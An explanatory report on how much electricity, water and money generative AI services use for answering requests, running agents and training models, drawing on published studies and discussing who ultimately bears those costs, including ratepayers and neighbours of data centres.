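# The energy, water and monetary cost of running generative AI services, and who pays it

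## What is being counted, and who can be made to pay

Generative AI services produce text, images, video or computer code on request. The best known are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each depends on a large language model, a program that calculates with billions of stored numbers called weights. The company sets these weights in advance by running the program over an enormous body of text. The calculations run on specialised chips, which turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and many data centres use water to remove that heat. Users pay for some of this through subscriptions and fees. Investors, other electricity customers, taxpayers and people who live near the facilities may end up paying too, but their shares are harder to work out than the amount of electricity used. Most research on electricity bills concerns the United States.

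### What happens to a request

A question typed on a phone travels over the internet to a data centre, a building full of servers (computers that do work for users elsewhere). *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's network sends each prompt to a machine that connects trays of AI chips to a host tray with ordinary processors and memory. Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which do many simple calculations at once.

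Software first cuts the text into tokens, each a short word or part of a word. A typical book contains about 100,000 tokens (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026, *The environmental impact of ICT*). The model processes the whole prompt and keeps the intermediate results in memory. It then writes its answer one token at a time. The chips have to read the model's weights again for every new token, so a 400-token answer takes about 400 such steps.

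That repeated reading uses a lot of energy, but many users can share it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (*Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches*, 2026) ran a small language model on one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, and measured the energy of a single writing step. The step used 2.66 joules with one request on the chip and 9.15 joules with 256 (3,600 joules make one watt-hour), so the chip produced 256 times as many tokens for about three and a half times the energy. Providers therefore process many users' requests together on the same chips, a practice called batching.

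The user may not see how much work a request involves. Mytton's *Energy use of AI inference* points out that an AI agent, a system in which a model plans and carries out a task over many steps, can turn one instruction into a chain of model calls, searches and checks. A figure for energy per request therefore means little without a description of the kind of request.

The heat then has to leave the building. Ostrovsky (2026) explains in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that in modern AI data centres, a liquid coolant runs through metal plates that take up heat from the servers, then passes it to a separate stream of water, which releases it outdoors. Engineers express the overhead of running the building as power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1 would mean no overhead. In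 *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory put the 2024 average at about 1.15 for American facilities serving AI equipment and 1.45 for all American data centres.

At a PUE of 1.15, roughly an eighth of the electricity goes to cooling, power conversion and other overhead. Ostrovsky writes that the chips take less than half of an AI data centre's power, with a significant share of the rest going to cooling. Both can be true only if most of the power that doesn't go to the chips runs other computing equipment, such as host processors, memory and network switches. PUE also doesn't measure what the computers are doing, so a hall full of idle chips can have an excellent PUE.

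The matching figure for water is water usage effectiveness (WUE), the litres a data centre consumes on site for each kilowatt-hour its computing equipment uses. Water counts as consumed if it evaporates or otherwise doesn't return to its source. WUE excludes the water that power stations use to generate the electricity.

### Training and inference

Everything so far concerns inference, which is running a finished model to produce answers. Training is the earlier computation that sets the model's weights. Both use compute, which in this field means chip time and the capacity to supply it.

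"The cost of training" can mean the cost of only the final run that produced the released model, or it can also include experiments, dead ends and models that were never released. According to Ostrovsky, AI companies use many times as much compute on this other work as on final runs. Inference already seems to take most of the power. Smith and colleagues assume, based on information from the market-research firm Omdia, that training accounted for about 35% of the power that AI servers drew in the United States in 2024, and that its share will fall to roughly 20% by 2030.

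### Power, energy and the busiest hour

Watts measure power, the rate at which something uses electricity, and watt-hours measure energy, the amount it uses over time. For example, a 40-watt bulb that burns for five hours uses 200 watt-hours, according to *Measuring electricity*, a guide from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). The average American household uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, according to EIA's *Energy use in homes*. That averages 1.2 kilowatts, though the same house will draw several times as much on a hot evening with the oven and the air conditioning on.

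One chatbot answer uses very little electricity (0.24 watt-hours for Google's median text prompt, by Elsworth and colleagues' accounting), but a 100-megawatt data centre running at full power all year would use as much as about 83,000 average American homes.

The grid has to supply both quantities. Power plants must generate enough energy for everyone over the year, and enough plants and lines must be running in the busiest hour to meet everyone's demand at once. Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study, that engineers size the American system for peaks that in some places come less than once a year. Average demand is 53% of peak demand, according to the Nicholas Institute's slides for the study, also titled *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025). Much of the equipment therefore stands idle for much of the year, but ratepayers, the households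 and businesses that buy power at regulated rates, still pay for it.

A new data centre can raise or lower other customers' costs. If it draws power mostly when the grid has room to spare, the utility sells more electricity from equipment it already owns and can spread the fixed cost over more kilowatt-hours. If it adds to demand in the busiest hour, someone has to build more capacity. Norris and colleagues estimate that the American grid could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand, about a tenth of the national peak, provided the new customers cut back by an average of 0.25% of their maximum yearly use. The estimate shows how much the need for new capacity depends on a few hours a year, although it leaves out transmission limits and they don't suggest that the country can do without new plants.

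Forecasts of data-centre demand mix energy use with grid connection capacity, and converting one into the other takes an assumption. Smith and colleagues expect American data centres to use 649 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours) in 2030 in their central case, within a range of 521 to 843. That is an average draw of about 74 gigawatts. But data-centre operators request far larger grid connections than they use on average, partly for backup and maintenance. The Berkeley team assumes that average use is half the requested capacity, which gives 148 gigawatts of connections, but says that this assumption is not well documented.

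AI companies face the same problem with their own machines. They need enough servers to meet peak demand, so many servers are lightly used at other times. Smith and colleagues assume that inference servers will average 20% of their maximum workload in 2030, compared with 80% for training servers, and that an idle AI server still draws 20% of its rated power. Some industry experts told them the idle figure could be as high as 50%. When the team raised idle power and workload by ten percentage points each, while keeping the number of servers the same, its forecast for 2030 rose by a fifth.

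### Data centres also do other work

Most data centres do work unrelated to generative AI, such as storing photographs and company records, streaming video, processing payments and hosting websites. Figures for data centres include this other work, although people often treat them as figures for AI in news reports and political arguments.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates that all data centres accounted for 1.5% of the world's electricity demand in 2025. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives their consumption that year as 485 terawatt-hours and projects 950 for 2030. The agency expects consumption at AI-focused data centres to triple over those five years, reaching 465 terawatt-hours according to Jones (2026), in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*. That implies about 155 terawatt-hours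 in 2025, just under a third of the total for all data centres. The agency's slides, *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), show consumption at conventional data centres growing by 40% over the same period, which implies a slightly lower AI figure for 2025, nearer 140.

On these numbers, AI-focused sites account for about two-thirds of the increase to 2030, much more than their share of the total. This matters for bills because utilities have to build infrastructure when demand grows.

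Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centres used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. Of the 30.9 million servers then running, 4.2 million had AI chips. In their central forecast, AI servers use 55% of data-centre electricity by 2030, not counting the electricity used to cool them.

All of these splits are rough. The IEA, as cited by Rottenberg and colleagues, gives three reasons: AI and other computing tasks are getting harder to tell apart, companies publish little about how much energy each kind of work uses, and studies define AI differently. Agents make the separation harder still because, as Mytton notes in *AI data center energy in 2026*, they use ordinary processors, storage, databases and networks as well as AI chips. Counting only AI chips will miss some of the electricity that AI uses. "AI" is also broader than generative AI, since it includes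 systems that rank social-media posts or forecast the weather.

### One more answer, the average answer, and money already spent

People who argue about the cost of an AI answer often mean different costs. In Luo and colleagues' measurements, a request that has the chip to itself uses 2.66 joules per token generated. In a batch of 256, the average is about 0.036 joules (9.15 divided by 256). Adding one more request to a batch that is already running uses even less, about 0.025 joules per token, because the chip already has to read the model's weights for the other users' requests.

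These figures cover only the chip. A fuller average would also include the host processors, idle machines and cooling. Elsworth and colleagues include all three in their figure for Google, but leave out training, the wider internet and the user's own device.

Sunk costs are money that a company has spent and can't get back. Once it has bought its chips and trained its model, refusing to answer a question saves only a little electricity. A company can therefore earn more from each answer than the answer adds to its costs and still lose a great deal of money overall. The distinction between sunk costs and the cost of each answer weakens over longer periods. If a service keeps growing, its owner will need more chips and probably a new model, partly because of today's extra requests.

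Prices needn't follow any of these costs closely. Most providers charge businesses by the token, with a higher rate for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. Luo and colleagues ran eight requests of real-world sizes as one batch and divided up the energy in two ways. The first followed token prices. The second used the Shapley value, a standard method of fair division, which assigned each request the energy it added, averaged over every order in which the eight could have joined the batch. One request with a long prompt and a short answer was assigned 356 joules by token price and 127 by the Shapley value. Both methods divided the same total, so token prices assigned other requests in the batch less than their fair share.

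### Who might pay

Users pay an AI company, which either owns its chips or rents them from a cloud company. Whoever runs the data centre pays the electricity and water utilities, and the utilities pay for power plants, lines and pipes.

Revenue from users doesn't have to cover all these costs as they arise, because investors and lenders can supply the difference, and they supply a lot of it. The largest technology companies' capital spending, much of it on data centres, passed $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects it to rise by a further 75% in 2026. The agency says data-centre investment now exceeds what the companies can fund from their own balance sheets.

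People can pay for generative AI without buying anything from an AI company. A data centre's utility may pass some of the cost of new lines and plants on to its other customers, and taxpayers give up revenue when a government grants a data centre a tax break. Neighbours may also be exposed to air pollution. Ostrovsky cites an analysis by University of Tennessee researchers, who found that nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant that aggravates lung disease, spiked in Memphis neighbourhoods after the AI company xAI installed gas turbines for a nearby data centre.

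Whoever pays a bill may be able to pass the cost on to someone else. Economists use the term incidence for how the cost is finally divided. Suppose a utility spends $100 million on lines and transformers for a new data centre. The utility pays the contractors, then recovers the money through its rates. If the regulator assigns the whole sum to the data centre, the operator may raise the rent it charges an AI company. The AI company may raise its prices, or hold them and lose more of its investors' money. If it raises them, a law firm that subscribes may add the increase to its clients' fees. If the regulator instead spreads the $100 million over all the utility's customers, households that have never used a chatbot pay part of it. The IEA notes that this division of costs is ultimately up to policymakers.

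Who ends up paying a cost depends a good deal on who can refuse to pay it. A chatbot user can switch to a rival or stop using chatbots, which limits what the AI company can charge. Investors can't easily recover the money they have put in, but they can decline to put in more. A household usually has only one electricity network to buy from and can't do without electricity, so it tends to keep paying any costs added to its rates.

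Fuel prices, storm repairs and the replacement of old lines also raise electricity rates, so a higher bill does not prove that a data centre caused the increase. Showing that a household is paying AI's costs requires an estimate of what its bill would have been if the data centre had never opened. Where the grid had spare capacity, the bill might have been higher without the data centre.

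## Energy used to answer a request

The electricity behind one answer depends on how much power the server draws, how fast it writes and how long the answer is. PUE adds the building's overhead:

energy per answer = server power × PUE ÷ tokens per second × tokens written

"Tokens per second" means the server's combined output for all users, which is far higher than the speed any one of them sees. If power is in watts, the result is in joules, and dividing by 3,600 converts it to watt-hours.

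Suppose a server with eight AI chips draws 8 kilowatts in a building with a PUE of 1.2, for a total of 9,600 watts. If it generates 5,000 tokens per second, each token takes 1.92 joules and a 500-token answer takes 960 joules, or about 0.27 watt-hours. If it generates only 500 tokens per second, the same answer takes about 2.7 watt-hours. These round numbers are close to real ones. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) applies essentially the same formula to a server with eight H100 chips, assuming that it typically draws about 70% of its 10.2-kilowatt maximum.

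### Why early estimates were too high

Batching is the main reason one server might generate text ten times as fast as another with the same chips. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the power of a whole two-chip server running Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights. With one request arriving each second, the server drew 1,185 watts and generated 401 tokens per second, or 2.96 joules per token. With 16 arriving each second, power rose by about a sixth, to 1,375 watts, while output nearly quadrupled, to 1,494 tokens per second, which reduced the energy per token to 0.92 joules.

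In a widely quoted 2023 estimate, the researcher Alex de Vries put the average ChatGPT query at 2.9 watt-hours, close to the figure for the slow server in the example above. Oviedo and colleagues object that this estimate assumes no batching. Some measurements also leave out batching, including those from the public benchmark AI Energy Score, which sends its test models one request at a time. Its result for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B is about 1 watt-hour per query after Oviedo and colleagues convert it to a common number format. Two measurements of the same model under more realistic loads found 0.04 and 0.05 watt-hours. Across the cases Oviedo and colleagues compare, estimates that ignore batching and similar techniques are 4 to 20 times too high.

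Error explains only part of the gap. De Vries was describing an older model on older chips, and Oviedo and colleagues credit part of the fall since then to smaller models, better hardware and better software. Three watt-hours is also a reasonable figure today for a long answer, but it is too high for the short questions people usually have in mind when they quote it.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

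The formula counts only the tokens a model writes, but the model must first read the prompt, which also uses energy. A chip can read many prompt tokens in parallel, which keeps its arithmetic circuits busy. When it writes, it spends much of each step waiting for data from memory. *AgentStop* (2026) includes a power trace from a laptop running a coding model. The power draw has sharp spikes while the model reads, then is lower and steadier while it writes.

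Each token read usually takes much less energy than each token written, but energy use doesn't rise linearly with length. *SweetSpot* (Pizzini Cavagna, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) derives an energy formula from the steps of the computation and tests it on models with 1 to 9 billion weights. One term grows with the square of the prompt's length, because the model compares the tokens in the prompt with one another. Another grows with the prompt's length multiplied by the answer's length, because the model refers back to the prompt for every token it writes. The formula matched the measurements to within about 2% on average.

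One study found that energy per written token was lowest for short or moderate prompts with medium-length answers. The worst combination of prompt and answer length used 33 times as much energy per token as the best. A one-line answer about a long document is inefficient by this measure because nearly all the energy goes into processing the document.

Model design affects how much more energy a model uses when its input is long. Chkir, Danish and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths*, lengthened the input to four small models from 128 to 1,800 tokens. Two models with an older design used 17 to 18% more energy per token generated, while two with newer designs, which store less data about earlier tokens or use only the most recent ones, used 3 to 4% more.

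In an ordinary chat, generating the answer uses most of the energy, so Oviedo and colleagues fix the prompt at 500 tokens and vary only the length of the answer. They warn that this simplification doesn't hold for very long prompts, such as 100,000 tokens. Coding agents often work with texts of that length.

### What Google measured

Most of these figures come from researchers' own machines, but Elsworth and colleagues could measure a live service for Google's August 2025 study of Gemini. They identified every model behind the Gemini app, including those that classify and route prompts, and recorded power at the power supplies of the machines running them. They added the energy used by idle machines kept in reserve and by building overhead, then divided the total by the number of prompts over a day or more.

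The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours. The AI chips accounted for 0.14 of that, the host processors and memory for 0.06, and idle machines and building overhead for 0.02 each. Elsworth and colleagues also made a narrower estimate of the kind common in earlier research, which counts only the AI chips and assumes they are busy. They approximated those conditions with data from the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres and got 0.10 watt-hours. Of the 0.14 watt-hour difference, 0.04 comes from choosing efficient sites and 0.10 from counting only the AI chips.

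The comprehensive figure had fallen 33-fold in a year. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a 23-fold reduction to better models and a 1.4-fold reduction to keeping machines busier, which together make roughly 33 after rounding. (The 47-fold fall in energy that Bistline and colleagues (2026) give in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, a white paper from the climate-software company Watershed, is actually Google's figure for emissions from electricity.)

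Several techniques contributed to the 23-fold reduction. Gemini uses a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the model's weights to produce each token. Google also trains small models to imitate large ones, stores numbers with fewer digits, and has a small model draft several tokens that the large model checks together. Smaller models also leave memory free to process more requests at once.

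Some of the 33-fold drop in electricity per median prompt comes from using a different model, rather than from doing the same computation more efficiently. Google's "median prompt" figure is the average for one model, not the middle value in a list of individual prompts. Elsworth and colleagues calculate the average energy per prompt for each model, rank the models by that average, and publish the average for the model that serves the middle prompt. If Google moves everyday questions from a large model to a small one, it saves electricity and the figure drops, even if neither model has become more efficient.

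### OpenAI's figure and a simulation

OpenAI has published much less than Google about the energy used to answer a request. In June 2025 Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that "the average query uses about 0.34 watt-hours" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Altman didn't say whether OpenAI had measured or estimated the number, which equipment it covers, or how long an average query is. The number is an average, so it isn't directly comparable with Google's median.

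In a study later published in *Joule*, Oviedo and colleagues, who all work for Microsoft, estimated the energy used per answer from published speeds for three open-weight models (models anyone can download). Each model had more than 200 billion weights and ran on fully loaded H100 servers. They drew 10,000 random combinations of answer length, server power and PUE, and applied the formula to each. For answers with a median length of 300 tokens, the median result was 0.31 watt-hours, and the middle half of the results ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 watt-hours.

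For answers roughly 15 times longer, with a median of 5,000 tokens, the median energy per request rose to 3.91 watt-hours. Answers this long are common with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The estimate may be too low, because the simulation assumes that servers keep up their speed on very long answers, when in practice they slow down. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the simulation gives a median of 10.6 watt-hours, while a benchmark measurement, adjusted to the same kind of chip, gives 20.9. Much of the difference is because the measured answers were longer, averaging about 11,300 tokens.

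The close agreement between 0.24, 0.31 and 0.34 watt-hours is only partly reassuring, because the figures cover different models and different mixes of questions, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what the third is based on. Still, they make it hard to believe that a typical short answer from a large, busy service used several watt-hours in 2025.

Oviedo and colleagues also estimate how much further the energy could fall with techniques that are already in use or nearly ready. They expect changes to models to cut energy use by a factor of 1.5 to 10, changes to the software that runs them by 1.5 to 5, and changes to chips and buildings by 1.5 to 2.5. Because these categories overlap, they estimate a combined factor of 8 to 20, well below the product of the three upper limits. This forecast depends on smaller or simplified models giving equally good answers.

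### Differences between tasks, models and chips

*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reports the broadest set of direct energy measurements. The researchers ran 46 models on seven tasks, in 1,858 configurations, on Nvidia's H100 and its newer B200 chips. They used the kind of software that commercial services use and let the batches of requests fill up.

On the B200, an average chat answer took 184 joules (0.05 watt-hours) and an average answer to a hard science question, with reasoning switched on, took 4,625 joules (1.3 watt-hours). That is 25 times as much, although the reasoning answers were only about ten times as long. Chung and colleagues explain the rest with one model, Qwen 3 32B, which can work with or without reasoning:

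| | Chat | Problem solving with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens written | 627 | 7,035 |
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 |
| Joules per token at the largest batch | 0.151 | 0.312 |
| Joules per answer | 95 | 2,192 |

Longer answers use more energy because they contain more tokens. They also take up more of the chip's memory while the model is writing them, so fewer requests fit in a batch and the energy used per token rises.

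These figures cover only the GPUs. In Google's fleet, total energy use was 1.72 times that of the AI chips alone. At that ratio, the average chat answer would take about 0.09 watt-hours and the average reasoning answer about 2.2. The chat figure is below Google's partly because many of the models compared are fairly small.

The energy a model uses per token depends less on its total size than on how much of it is active for each token. A mixture-of-experts version of Qwen 3 with 30 billion weights, of which 3 billion are active at a time, used 3.56 times less energy per token than the 32-billion version, which uses all its weights. Total size also affects energy use, since a bigger model has to be spread over more chips. The 235-billion version used more energy than the 32-billion one even though only 22 billion of its weights are active.

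When both chips had to meet the same response speed, the newer B200 used less energy than the older H100 in 88% of Chung and colleagues' language-model comparisons. The median saving was 35%, but the B200's energy use ranged from 82% below the H100's to 53% above it. The H100 sometimes used less energy when replies had to come quickly, because several H100s sharing the work could run larger batches within the time limit than one or two B200s could.

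The image and video models in these tests start from random noise and refine the whole output over many passes, so the energy used depends on the number of passes, the resolution and, for video, the number of frames. Energy per image varied 20-fold between models, and model size predicted it poorly. Hunyuan-DiT 1.2, with 1.5 billion weights, used more energy than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 8.1 billion, largely because it makes 50 passes instead of 28.

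Generating one video took about 7 to 320 watt-hours of GPU energy (26 kilojoules to 1.16 megajoules), ten to a hundred times as much as an image, or more. The highest figure is for 129 frames at 720p, about five seconds of video at 24 frames a second. That much energy could generate more than 6,000 chat answers at the average of 0.05 watt-hours each.

Chung and colleagues found that questions with an image used 1.1 to 5.2 times as much energy per token as text-only questions, and questions with a video used 1.3 to 15 times as much. Part of the increase occurs because the GPU sits idle while CPUs prepare the images.

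### Newer measurements of reasoning

Luo, Li and colleagues gave one model the same mathematics problems with its reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning made the answers longer but hardly changed the energy used per token. On competition problems, it raised the average answer from 5,991 tokens to 10,506 and the energy from about 50 watt-hours to 87. On an easier set, it increased the number of tokens by only 21%.

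Luo, Li and colleagues ran these problems one at a time, so there was no batch to shrink. That is why the last result seems to conflict with the table above, where reasoning doubled the energy per token. Running the problems one at a time also explains the high totals. At the 0.92 joules per token the same server used when busy, 10,506 tokens would take about 2.7 watt-hours, although a real service probably couldn't keep its batches that full with such long answers.

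More recent measurements, from October 2026, suggest that reasoning often isn't the efficient way to get a good result. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (2026) reports test scores and GPU energy for many models with reasoning on and off. Of the 21 configurations that no other beat on both score and energy, 15 had reasoning off, and the other 6 were among the 42 tested with reasoning on. Token counts are also an imperfect substitute for energy measurements. Token counts and energy per token each varied several-fold, and ranking two configurations by tokens alone gave the wrong order in 18 to 24% of cases.

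### Agents

At every step of a task, an agent sends the model the full record so far. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the record is 100,000 tokens long after 50 steps, but the model has received about 2.5 million tokens in total.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang et al., 2026) counted the tokens that agents running on eight leading models used on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. The agents used around 1,000 times as many tokens as a chat about code, and they read most of those tokens rather than writing them. Token use was also hard to predict. Across four runs of the same model on the same problem, the highest token count was typically about twice the lowest, and the gap could reach 30-fold. Using more tokens didn't reliably improve accuracy, which levelled off in the runs with higher token counts, where agents often viewed and edited the same files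 repeatedly.

A request that uses a thousand times as many tokens doesn't necessarily use a thousand times as much energy, because most of those tokens are text the model has already processed. Providers cache the intermediate results from earlier steps, and retrieving them takes much less computation than processing the text again. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) compared three coding systems and found that the one with the fewest total tokens used the most energy.

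Luo, Li and colleagues directly measured the energy an AI agent used on 50 of the SWE-bench problems. Each problem took an average of 2,989 kilojoules, or 830 watt-hours, more than 3,000 times the energy of Google's median prompt. The GPUs drew only 56% of the power. Their draw fell from about 800 watts to 150 while the agent ran commands and tests, but the rest of the server stayed busy.

A large provider would use less energy because it would handle other people's requests during the agent's pauses. In this experiment, a single agent had the whole server to itself for about 35 minutes per problem. The agent wrote roughly 51,000 tokens per problem, which would take about 13 watt-hours at the busy-server rate. That estimate leaves out most of the energy used to read the growing record, so the figure for a well-run service is probably between 13 and 830 watt-hours. No provider has published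 a measurement that would narrow this range.

Some users have tried to estimate energy use from their own records. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, took the token counts that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, saves on the user's computer and multiplied them by estimates of energy per token. He estimated that his median session used 41 watt-hours. Hausfather (2026), in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, did the same for eight weeks of his own work. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls, which processed 3.2 billion tokens, 96% of them read from the cache. His best estimate of the total is 170 kilowatt-hours, within a range of 70 to 330, or about 150 watt-hours per prompt. He put his median session at about 600 watt-hours.

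The energy used in the two men's sessions differs 15-fold, mainly because the number of tokens differs 17-fold (about 10 million against 592,000). The estimates per token are nearly the same. Hausfather describes himself as an unusually heavy user, and his work included large data analyses with several agents running at once, so his total is a poor guide to the average customer's use. He used an average of 3 kilowatt-hours a day, about a tenth of an American household's consumption.

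More elaborate agent set-ups tend to use more energy. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compares several set-ups for software work across 15 combinations of task and hardware. A model without an agent used the least energy in 11 of them, and a team of agents never used the least. However, the team was the most accurate at finding security flaws.

Savings per token can also disappear over a whole task. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) compared versions of two models that store each weight in 4 or 8 bits, using 29 automatically checked agent tasks. The 4-bit versions generally used less energy per token, but they sometimes needed so many more tokens to finish that they used up to 3.5 times as much energy per completed task. Mytton argues for this reason that energy per completed task is now a more useful measure than energy per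 prompt. It is harder to standardise, though, because tasks vary much more than chat messages do.

### Objections to the published figures

Critics are right that a median hides heavy use. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small share of prompts, some of them very long, uses a disproportionate amount of energy and would pull up an average. The median is reasonable for describing a typical prompt, but multiplying it by the number of prompts gives the wrong total. With Google's method, the error could be large. If 60% of prompts went to a model averaging 0.24 watt-hours and 40% to one averaging 3, the published median would be 0.24 watt-hours, while the true average would be 1.34.

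Google hasn't released its average, but a simulation by Oviedo and colleagues gives an idea of how far it could exceed the median. They calculate that a billion ordinary queries use 0.73 gigawatt-hours, including an allowance for spare machines and networks. Without that allowance, the average is about 0.56 watt-hours per query, nearly twice their median of 0.31. If a tenth of the queries are long, the total rises to 1.7 gigawatt-hours, with about 60% of it used by the long queries. Estimating agents' energy use from the published rate for chat prompts produces an even larger error. At that rate, Hausfather's 1,138 prompts would have used about 0.3 kilowatt-hours instead of 170.

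A second complaint is that companies decide for themselves what to count. Kogod School of Business' *Our Approach to Learning* notes that independent experts have criticised Google's study for its omissions. But Google's choice of equipment raised its reported figure, because it counted more equipment than most academic studies do. Independent tests also give similar figures. The benchmark run by Chung's group measured 0.21 watt-hours of GPU energy for an answer of about 370 tokens from Llama 3.1 405B, a large model. Scaled up by Google's ratio of 1.72, that is 0.36 watt-hours.

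The energy uses Google left out, especially training, could still matter. Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. That is roughly double the usual estimates for the answer alone, a significant difference but a small one compared with the gap between a chat message and an agent's task. Nobody can estimate what OpenAI's figure leaves out, because Altman didn't say what it covers.

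The lack of disclosure is the most serious problem. Google's study describes one product in May 2025, and Anthropic, according to Hausfather, has published no energy figure per prompt or per token. Outsiders can estimate a service's energy use from how fast it responds. In *This Is Taking Too Long*, Krupp, Banwari and colleagues (2026) timed two models on the online service of the French company Mistral and on six kinds of GPU that they ran themselves, then estimated the service's energy use from the power their GPUs drew. They concede that similar timings don't prove which chips Mistral uses.

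Outsiders also can't infer much about batching from a service's speed. A worked example in *Token Arena* (2026), which compares live services, uses the power and speed of one very large chip to calculate 6.5 joules per token, then gets 0.18 joules after allowing for other users sharing the chip. The assumption about sharing, which no customer can check, changes the answer 36-fold. Outside estimates can also be far off in practice. Bistline and colleagues cite an estimate, based partly on response speeds, of 1.6 to 2.2 watt-hours for a medium-length Gemini prompt, while Google measured 0.24 watt-hours for its median prompt. The prompts may have differed in length, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of seven to nine times.

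Estimates of agents' energy use depend heavily on how much energy it takes to reread a token from the cache. Hausfather assumed it takes a tenth of the energy of a fresh token, because Anthropic charges a tenth of the price. If the true share is 1%, his estimate for an average day falls from 3 kilowatt-hours to 1.2, and if it is 25%, the estimate rises to 5.9.

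## Energy and money spent on training

Almost all of the figures for answering a request leave out the electricity that went into making the model. Developers rarely publish that amount, so outsiders reconstruct it from the hardware:

training energy = number of chips × hours × average power per chip × allowance for other equipment × PUE

Multiplying the number of chips by the hours they run gives chip-hours, and multiplying chip-hours by the hourly rental price per chip gives the cost. The rental price normally covers electricity, so adding a separate power bill would count it twice.

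### Estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-4.5

The research group Epoch AI estimated the energy used to train Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It started from 246 million hours on H100 chips, or 200,000 chips running for 51 days. An H100 draws at most 700 watts, and Epoch AI assumed an average of three-quarters of that. It multiplied this by 2.03 for network switches and other equipment around the chips, and by a PUE of 1.2. This gives about 1.28 kilowatt-hours per chip-hour and about 310 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or 310 million kilowatt-hours, for the whole run. At roughly $2 per chip-hour, the run cost about $490 million.

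That much electricity would supply nearly 30,000 average American homes for a year. Ostrovsky compares the same run to a town of 4,000 Americans. The town is far smaller because Ostrovsky counts all the energy the country uses per person, including fuel for vehicles and factories.

Epoch AI also calculated the cost by adding the value the chips lost during the run to an electricity bill at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, and again got $490 million. Electricity made up $25 million to $62 million of that, or 5 to 13%, so even doubling the power price would have raised the cost of the run only modestly.

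The estimate's weak point is the number of chip-hours, which Epoch AI extrapolated from known details of Grok 3's training and from xAI's often vague public statements. A Stanford report estimates the run's emissions at 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, compared with Epoch AI's 154,000, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Stanford Number That Reframes the AI Debate*. If Stanford assumed the same gas-fired power, its figure implies about 150 GWh.

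Epoch AI published ranges rather than single values for the inputs for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. It estimated the number of chips partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. The table shows the results of multiplying these ranges together. The middle column uses the geometric mean of each range, and the energy figures assume Grok 4's 1.28 kilowatt-hours per chip-hour.

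| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Chip-hours | 86 million | 185 million | 396 million |
| Energy | 110 GWh | 240 GWh | 510 GWh |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3.00 |
| Cost | $130 million | $390 million | $1.2 billion |

The range between the outer columns is somewhat wider than the real uncertainty, because the number of chips, the duration and the price are unlikely to be all at the low end or all at the high end of their ranges.

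When the size of the cluster is unknown, researchers estimate chip-hours by dividing the number of operations in the run by the number a chip can do in an hour, then allowing for the time the chip spends waiting. Training a recent leading model takes around 10²⁶ operations, according to Ostrovsky. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips of this class achieve 15 to 35% of their maximum speed in the main phase of training. A run of 10²⁶ operations would then take 80 to 187 million chip-hours, use roughly 100 to 240 GWh, and cost roughly $120 million to $560 million at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

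Older energy figures that still circulate are far smaller. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi, 2026) lists published estimates of 1.3 GWh for OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, and 0.4 GWh for BLOOM, an open model from 2022. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 is about 240 times the GPT-3 estimate. The cost of the most expensive training run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026.

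Not every new model continues the trend. The final training run for GPT-5 used less computation than the one for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, although developing GPT-5 probably took more if you count experiments.

### The final run and the work around it

Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. They put the share at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The rest of the spending went to work such as experiments, unreleased models and the generation of artificial training data.

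MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because it depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the company's Hailuo models, the estimate falls to 12.2%, with a range of 6.4% to 23.5%.

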